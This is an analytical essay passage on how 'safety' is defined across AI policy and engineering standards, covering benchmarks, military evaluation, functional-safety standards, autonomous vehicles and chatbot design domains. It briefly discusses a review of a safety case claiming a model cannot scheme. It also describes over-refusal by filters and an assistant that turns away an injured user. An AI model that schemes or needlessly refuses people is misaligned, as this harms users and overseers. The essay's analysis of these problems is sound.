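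European standards bodies treat cybersecurity and risk management for AI as separate subjects. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a draft on cybersecurity, which went out for consultation in the same month as the draft on risk management.

### A score read as tolerable risk

An official may take a high benchmark score as evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. This could happen under the ban on intimate images. Suppose a provider reports that its image generator refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, the best result in its industry. If people make 100,000 such requests a day, and the test requests are typical of them, the system still produces 1,000 illegal images daily. The regulator can't determine from the score whether that is "sufficiently" few. This problem is still hypothetical, because the ban is new and the example is invented.

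American road-safety officials made a related, well-documented mistake. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a driver died in Florida in 2016, and closed the investigation in January 2017 having found no defect. It reported that the rate of crashes with an airbag deployment had fallen by almost 40 per cent, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane.

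Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued for the data and published its analysis in 2019. For most of the roughly 44,000 cars, the mileage records had gaps. Such gaps can badly distort a crash rate. Eight crashes in 10 million miles is a rate of 0.8 per million, but if half the miles are missing from the records, the rate looks like 1.6. Only 5,714 cars had complete records, and among these the crash rate rose by 59 per cent after Autosteer was installed. Tesla objected that the firm had thrown out most of the data. The smaller group had few crashes, so the increase doesn't prove that Autosteer was dangerous either.

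The agency had explained in 2018 that it never assessed whether Autosteer worked, and had made only a "cursory" comparison to see whether the cars needed further investigation. The figure therefore played a part in an official decision, although the agency had other grounds for closing the case. The officials understood what "safety" meant, but they trusted a failure rate without checking how much driving it was based on. A benchmark score can mislead in the same way, since it contains no information about exposure.

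### A model approved instead of a use

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) compare testing AI models with certifying aircraft. An aviation authority certifies a particular design against particular requirements, not a generic "vehicle" for all purposes. They argue that a model's results on general tasks likewise can't show that it is fit to select targets or gather intelligence.

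Khlaaf and West's main example is Task Force Lima, which the US Department of Defense set up to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. They say the task force evaluated the models' general capabilities and did not build on established methods for defence systems. The department then disbanded it and created a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and West also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

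This documents a choice of method, and the warning shows that at least one senior official asked about use. Neither shows that the department approved a dangerous system because of a good general score, so the claim of harm still rests only on argument.

There is evidence that safety claims about models leave out how the models will be used. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. The reviewers found that the developers had not adequately specified the AI system or the organisation and people around it. The tests measured behaviour in specific tasks, but the developers claimed that the model lacked dangerous abilities altogether. It was also unclear which decision the safety case was meant to support. The reviewers judged it as if it supported a decision to deploy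 the model, a stricter standard than a research document would normally have to meet. An official who used it to decide on deployment would be assuming more than it establishes.

EU law deals with part of this problem. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documents, describe known ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. But the provider is exempt if it clearly stated that nobody should put the system to high-risk use. Suppose a firm adapts a general chatbot to decide which patients a clinic sees first, against the maker's stated terms. The exemption is fair to the maker, which never offered its product for this purpose. But the firm might have little information except published benchmark scores, which don't describe the clinic where the model will be used.

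### Established thresholds displaced

Khlaaf and West's larger argument is that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. It runs roughly as follows:

1. How much risk is tolerable is a question for society, and technical experts should only estimate the risk.
2. No legislature or other public body has yet settled the question for AI.
3. AI companies have filled the gap with their own limits, and describe them in borrowed terms such as "safety case".
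4. Military officials who know those terms may assume that a system meets the old standards, and approve one with only "a veneer of safety".

They take the first step from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸. In a country of 100 million people, these would mean 10,000 deaths a year and one death a year. (The passage that Khlaaf and West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million, which would be ten a year.)

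Google DeepMind's safety framework describes setting a target for a model's robustness "based on a safety case". Engineers work in the opposite order, first setting the target from the tolerable risk and then using the safety case to argue that the system meets it. Other companies' frameworks include claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe.

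Khlaaf and West also think that politicians can easily dismiss the word "safety" because AI researchers have detached it from the work engineers do to make systems safe. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would be won not by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as "reliable power plants". Power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety. Vance may have had other reasons to dismiss the word, such as a dislike of regulation, so Khlaaf and West's explanation is hard to test.

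The documents support the claim that companies use the terms differently. The fourth step is weaker, because Khlaaf and West mostly write that misused terms *can* mislead officials, and Task Force Lima is evidence about testing methods, not about anyone being misled. Khlaaf and West also accuse "AI safety" proponents of working to speed up military adoption, which doesn't fit the many people in that community who want governments to license the largest models or slow their development.

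The old thresholds were also less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. They cite the American military's safety standard as a model, but under that standard acceptable risk is whatever a designated authority is willing to accept. Starr's two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, so whoever chooses between them has wide discretion. Khlaaf and West also use an engineering term loosely themselves. They present safety integrity levels (SILs) as risk thresholds, in a table where SIL 2 corresponds to "Safety" of 99 to 99.9 per cent. That percentage is how often one protective function works when needed, which is not by itself a level of risk.

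The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that existing ways of managing risk may not fully cover the new risks. The National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems found this, though it was not responding to them. It thought that current tools for software might be adequate for some kinds of AI but not for generative AI. If so, a company that tries a new kind of test isn't necessarily evading the old ones. But the committee also wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before they put it into broad use. A company could use new methods to show this, but not if it also chooses its own threshold for passing.

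Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI fails in ways people don't, and that people have already used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable cars. These are good reasons not to rely on an average, but they are less convincing as reasons to ignore the comparison, because an officer may have to choose between a model and an exhausted analyst who also makes fatal mistakes.

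### The "risk case" in an official report

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, applies to AI the "risk case" that Charles Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod disaster. It recommends that regulators read a risk case by outside experts alongside the developer's safety case, which would put an AI system "on trial".

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 repeated the recommendation and cited their paper. It noted that a safety case may omit important risks, and suggested that a team of outside experts write a risk case to address this. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that safety authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence had already rejected risk cases. They add that Clymer and colleagues discussed the method only briefly.

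Anyone can follow the citation from one text to the next. The evidence here for the ministry's rejection is Feakins and colleagues' account. A government adviser who read only the international report would not learn that the method had a history, or that people with long experience of safety cases had rejected it.

It is less clear that the advice was bad. The ministry turned down a replacement, but it may have had no objection to a second document by independent critics. Assurance 2.0 leaves the search for defeaters to the people who write the case, and outsiders would be less tempted to list only the easy ones. Asking for both documents would probably waste some effort at worst. The greater danger is that a regulator would treat the arrangement as proven because it appears in an official report among methods from aviation and medicine.

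### What the engineers' sense would leave out

Adopting the engineers' definition everywhere would solve some of these problems for policymakers but create others. A hiring program that rejects qualified women doesn't injure anyone or damage anything, so under Guide 51 it may cause no harm, except perhaps to the health of the people it rejects. The EU can regulate such a program as high-risk only because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

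The EU's draft risk management standard is an attempt to apply the engineers' procedure to rights. A provider would estimate how likely and how severe a violation would be, then compare the result with its own criteria. The clear benefit is that providers have to look for discrimination before anyone complains. But while engineers accept that a few brakes in a million will fail, courts don't normally excuse unlawful discrimination just because it was rare. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions at all. An annex to the draft discusses how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interfering with them.

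Manipulation is also hard to fit into the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for hours may be working as its provider intended, with no malfunction for an assessor to find. It then wouldn't be a safety component unless the provider had given it a protective purpose. The Act bans some manipulative systems in a separate article, and the code of practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

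Loss of control poses a different problem because governments want to know about systems that don't exist yet. An official who accepted only a completed hazard analysis would have nothing to read until a company had built the system. The code instead calls for companies to watch for warning signs in each new model, which is less rigorous than an engineer would like but can begin earlier.

Instead of fighting over one word, officials could follow NIST's list, which has separate entries for safety, security, privacy and fairness, and ask for different evidence on each. But separate entries can lead to separate offices, and some dangers involve more than one. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers and changes a dose uses a security weakness to cause a safety problem, and each office may assume that the other is dealing with it. The British government's decision to stop its institute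 working on bias carries a similar risk. The decision does little harm if another public body has the staff and access to test AI models for discrimination, but a good deal if none does.

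## Attempts to fit machine learning into safety standards

The engineering definition of safety can apply to a system that contains a trained model, because it concerns the risk from the whole system and doesn't specify how the parts are made. But a manufacturer would have difficulty supplying the engineering evidence an official might ask for. Under IEC 61508, assessors judge software mainly by how carefully people specified, wrote and checked it. The program that runs a neural network may be only a few hundred lines long, and most of those lines run for every input, so an assessor could read all of them without learning whether the network recognises a hand.

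### Three uses and three classes

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance on this problem but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It covers three ways of using AI around a safety function.

The AI can be part of the safety function. On the machine with the blade, a camera and a neural network might detect a hand and trigger the brake. If the network misses the hand, nothing else stops the blade.

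The AI can instead control the equipment while an ordinary safety function protects people from its mistakes. For example, a trained model might choose the blade's speed while the switch on the cover cuts the power. This is the easiest arrangement to assess, but the AI still affects how dependable the protection must be. A chemical reactor that overheats once every two years may need a SIL 2 emergency shutdown. If a learned controller let it overheat only once in 20 years, the shutdown could be ten times as likely to fail when needed without increasing the overall risk, so SIL 1 would be enough.

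Developers can also use AI to design a safety function. A language model might write the control program for the interlock, and engineers would then review and test that program like any other.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into classes, according to how far functional-safety standards can deal with it. The examples here are illustrations:

| Class | What developers and assessors can do | Example |
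|---|---|---|
| I | Apply existing functional-safety standards | A decision tree with six temperature thresholds, which fits on one page |
| II | Apply existing standards in part, and fill the gaps with other known methods | A small network that looks for hands through a fixed camera under constant lighting |
| III | Neither, because no known set of methods fills the gaps | A language model that reads operators' messages and decides when to shut down a plant |

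In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, criticised a draft of this scheme. They objected that the classes depend only on compliance with present or future standards, and not on the technology's own features, although the report exists because present standards neglect AI. A network could therefore move from class III to class II when somebody publishes a new test method, even if the network's weights stay the same. That is odd for a classification of technology, but it makes sense if the classes are meant to show what evidence an assessor can get.

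Steimers and Bömer also complained that the scheme rates AI inside a safety function as highly critical without considering the risk from the whole system. A camera that guards a dough cutter would get the same rating as one that guards a steel press. The omission matters less if engineers use the rating together with a SIL, which already reflects how badly someone could get hurt.

TR 5469 takes its definition of safety unchanged from IEC 61508, but it describes tolerable risk differently from Guide 51. In TR 5469, people accept this level of risk "based on the current state of the art", whereas Guide 51 refers to the current values of society. Suppose the best available detector misses one hand in 200. Under TR 5469, a manufacturer could argue that this is tolerable because nobody can do better, while under Guide 51 society could decide to do without the machine. The difference may be an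 oversight, but machine learning researchers also use "state of the art" to mean the best score on a benchmark.

### An aircraft that learns in flight

Peter Ladkin, who also criticised the IEC's definition of safety, thinks TR 5469 describes AI systems too narrowly. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) quotes its description of an AI system as a model, which holds knowledge, combined with an algorithm, which uses the model to produce output such as a prediction. According to TR 5469, the algorithm has to be correct but "itself does not play a functional safety role". Existing standards can therefore often cover the algorithm, much as they cover a software library.

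Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control. In 1989 a DC-10 lost all its normal flight controls, and its crew steered it to Sioux City using only the engines. NASA later fitted a similar aircraft, an MD-11, with a neural network that turned the pilots' usual commands into changes in engine thrust. The network learned before the flight and kept learning during it. Its outputs were commands to the aircraft rather than predictions, and a wrong command could have caused a crash. If this controller is the "algorithm", it clearly has a safety role.

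ISO/IEC could answer that the trained network is the model and that the algorithm is only the code that runs it. The description then fits if the network stops learning before anyone relies on it. If the network keeps learning in flight, the learning rule changes the weights after the assessors have finished, so that rule affects safety too. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines verification because the system gradually drifts from its tested behaviour.

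Ladkin proposes that assessors ask how accurate a model is on the queries the system will send it, and whether it can produce a chain of reasoning for its answers. A network that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan may be accurate even though "suspicious" has no exact definition. An assessor would have to establish that accuracy from experience and doctors' judgement.

TR 5469 is only advisory, but Ladkin points out that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. India has adopted TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard.

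### The third edition of IEC 61508

When Steimers and Bömer wrote, the committee revising IEC 61508 had no plans to cover AI. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1, does cover it. The draft applies to class I software, but to class II software only in combination with the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

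The draft of Part 1 mentions class III only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs such software. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL 3 computer running a class III model. The level would apply to the computer but not to the model's decisions, and a buyer could easily miss the difference.

The 2025 drafts were also inconsistent. The scope of Part 3, on software, lists classes I, II and III as covered, but in the foreword to the same draft, IEC (2025) says that all its requirements on AI only refer to outside guidance. A manufacturer who read only the scope might conclude that the standard had a procedure for class III.

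Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's (2026) summary of that text repeats the draft's description of the change as a "clarification" of the scope and does not list the classes. Manufacturers will have to check the published edition, which is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

TS 22440 is meant to turn the advice in TR 5469 into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI and adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If the third edition of IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440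 and keeps its draft wording, it will refer makers of class II systems to an unfinished document.

### Evidence for cars and aircraft

Standards for aircraft software traditionally require developers to trace the code back to requirements and, for more critical functions, to show that their tests run all of it. A neural network could meet the testing requirement with a single photograph, because nearly every line of its code runs on every input. Standards writers for cars and aircraft have therefore looked for other kinds of evidence.

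In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers derive requirements for the learned part from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and then have to show that their data are good and complete enough for those requirements. Suppose a car must detect a child at 50 metres in the dark. An assessor would ask how many pictures of children at night the developers used, where the pictures came from and who checked the labels. The developers would use the answers to argue that the vehicle is safe, along with test results and protections elsewhere in the car, such as radar.

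In aviation, the American organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been jointly developing a process standard for machine learning since 2019. SAE numbers it ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. Developers have to describe the conditions in which the model will work, set requirements for the data and test the trained model on data it has not seen. They also have to check that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested, which addresses the rounding problem that undermines some proofs about neural networks. The group has concentrated on models that stop learning before they are used in flight, so NASA's controller would fall outside this work.

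UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises the standard's definitions before proposing new ones. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so the people who write the case have considerable freedom to decide what "safe" means. The standard gives them long lists of points to consider, which make it harder to overlook a hazard.

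UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks from different hazards, whereas engineers using ISO 26262 usually judge each hazard separately. If a car has 50 hazards and each injures someone once in 10 million hours, each may look acceptable, but together they injure someone every 200,000 hours.

After the vehicle goes into service, its makers must track safety performance indicators, which can reveal flaws in the safety case that a line-by-line review before release could not. Suppose the safety case assumes the vehicle will pass within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 kilometres. If records show this happening five times as often, the safety case has failed even though no one has been hurt.

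### New definitions for automated vehicles

Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped to write UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor, think that the definitions themselves need to change. They argue from incidents such as those in San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Some robotaxis had stopped because they couldn't handle a situation safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash, but a stationary car can block a fire engine. There were no confirmed injuries in the 74 cases.

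Koopman and Widen trace such problems to the absence of a human driver. A human driver notices when the weather has become too bad to drive in, makes room for an ambulance and is expected to obey the law. Without a driver, the system has to do these things itself.

It also has to deal with many rare situations. If there are 10,000 different dangerous surprises and a car meets each one once in 100 million kilometres, it will meet one every 10,000 kilometres on average. Engineers can fix each surprise after it happens and still barely reduce how often surprises occur.

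| Term | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No unreasonable risk | Acceptable risk from the whole vehicle, as its safety case defines it | Meets every safety constraint, as a safety case shows |
| Harm or loss | Injury to people | Also harm to animals, property or the environment | Also damage to the system itself and wider costs to society |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability and severity of a loss | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, and its importance to the people affected |

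A safety constraint is a limit that the people affected set on the risk or on another property of the system. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians. Robotaxis cut the total to 50, but 40 of the dead are now pedestrians. Under the new definitions, a constraint on pedestrian deaths could make the robotaxis unacceptable even though they halved total deaths.

Koopman and Widen prefer "has acceptable safety" to "safe" and advise against using "safe" alone, much as Guide 51 does. They also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a car has to respond acceptably in environments its designers didn't expect.

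Koopman and Widen's definitions describe the fire engine problem better than the old ones, but they make it harder to say when a system is safe enough. Ladkin asked who accepts the risk. Koopman and Widen answer that the people affected do, which leaves open whom to include and what to do when they disagree. If cyclists want robotaxis to drive more slowly and ambulance crews want them to clear the road faster, a car may be unable to satisfy both.

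Koopman and Widen's new meaning of "loss" is also very broad. Their examples of safety problems include the possibility that robotaxis will draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. This resembles the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli found in AI research, but it comes from within safety engineering. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion and accept that standards such as ISO 26262 may keep narrower ones.

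### Stated conditions for a chatbot

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a small self-driving bus, it might be marked roads in one town, in daylight, without snow, at up to 40 kilometres per hour. In a 2023 paper, Khlaaf argued for keeping alignment and safety separate and proposed that developers write ODDs for general-purpose AI too. Analysts would then have a definite system to examine for hazards.

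The idea works well for a narrow product. Suppose a shop uses a language model to help adults fix washing machines, but only for faults they can reach without opening the electrical casing. An analyst can list the main hazards, such as electric shock, scalding and flooding, and look for ways to reduce each one.

It is much harder to write an ODD for a chatbot that people use for everything. An ODD of "any question from anyone" excludes nothing, so it doesn't help the analyst. The company could exclude medical questions, but people will ask them anyway, and this would count as foreseeable misuse under Guide 51. The company would need a filter. Suppose 2 per cent of a million daily conversations are medical and the filter catches 95 per cent of those. It would miss 1,000 a day. If it also blocked 1 per cent of the other conversations, that would be 9,800 needless refusals a day.

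Instruments can measure most of the limits of a bus's ODD, such as speed, position and light, but a conversation can leave its ODD mid-sentence. Someone using the washing machine assistant might write that the machine gave them a shock and their arm has tingled ever since. If the assistant replies that it can only discuss washing machines, it stays within its ODD but leaves an injured person without help, like a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine. By Koopman and Widen's reasoning, its designers should plan for such messages, for example by having it tell the person to get medical help at once.

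Khlaaf's proposal can still be useful for a general chatbot if the company writes a separate ODD for each use it has analysed. A company that had analysed 12 uses could publish its evidence for each, and a hospital or school could check whether its own use was among them. The company might dislike this because it sells the chatbot as suitable for almost anything, but Khlaaf could fairly reply that nobody has evidence for that claim.

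### A "provably safe" abstract, rewritten

Researchers could apply the same discipline to their papers without following any standard. Here is an invented abstract of a familiar kind:

> We present SafeCart, a provably safe controller that guarantees hospital delivery robots will navigate without collisions. In experiments, it achieved a 100 per cent safety rate and outperformed all baselines. Our results are a step towards robots that can be trusted around patients.

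Suppose the paper contains a correct proof about braking. The robot travels at 1 metre per second, its brakes take up to 0.2 seconds to act, and they then slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It therefore stops within 1.2 seconds, after covering

0.2 + 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.7 metres

In that time, a person who walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres. If the robot detects the person at least 2.5 metres away, it will have stopped before they meet. The experiments were 600 simulated trips without a collision. An engineer would want the abstract to state the harm, the system, the conditions, what the authors measured and how confident they are:

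> SafeCart controls a 40-kilogram delivery robot that moves through hospital corridors at up to 1 metre per second. The only harm we consider is injury to a person hit by the moving robot. We prove that the robot stops before contact if its detector reports the person at least 2.5 metres away, the person approaches at no more than 1.5 metres per second, and the brakes act within 0.2 seconds and slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second every second. The proof does not cover the detector, a neural network that missed 12 of 3,000 people in recordings from one hospital. Nobody in the recordings was lying on the floor. The robot hit nobody in 600 simulated trips, which puts the collision rate for similar trips below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. We have not tested the robot among patients or established what rate a hospital could tolerate.

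A hospital that planned 200 trips a day could work out from this version that the simulations are consistent with up to one collision a day. It would also know to ask about patients who have fallen.

The new abstract is nearly four times as long as the old one, and the extra length is the smallest drawback for the authors. They had to measure how often the detector misses people, which the proof didn't require. They also had to present a general method as being for one robot in one kind of building, so someone working on farm robots may not realise that it could be useful there too. The new abstract omits the comparison with earlier methods, though the authors could restore it in a sentence.

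The rewritten abstract would probably hurt the team most in peer review. Reviewers would read that the proof leaves out the neural network and that nobody tested the robot among patients, and a reviewer looking for reasons to reject the paper could copy out both points. A rival team whose paper had the same weaknesses but the old kind of abstract might get a better score. One team can't easily remove that disadvantage, but a conference could by requiring the same five items from everyone who calls a system safe.
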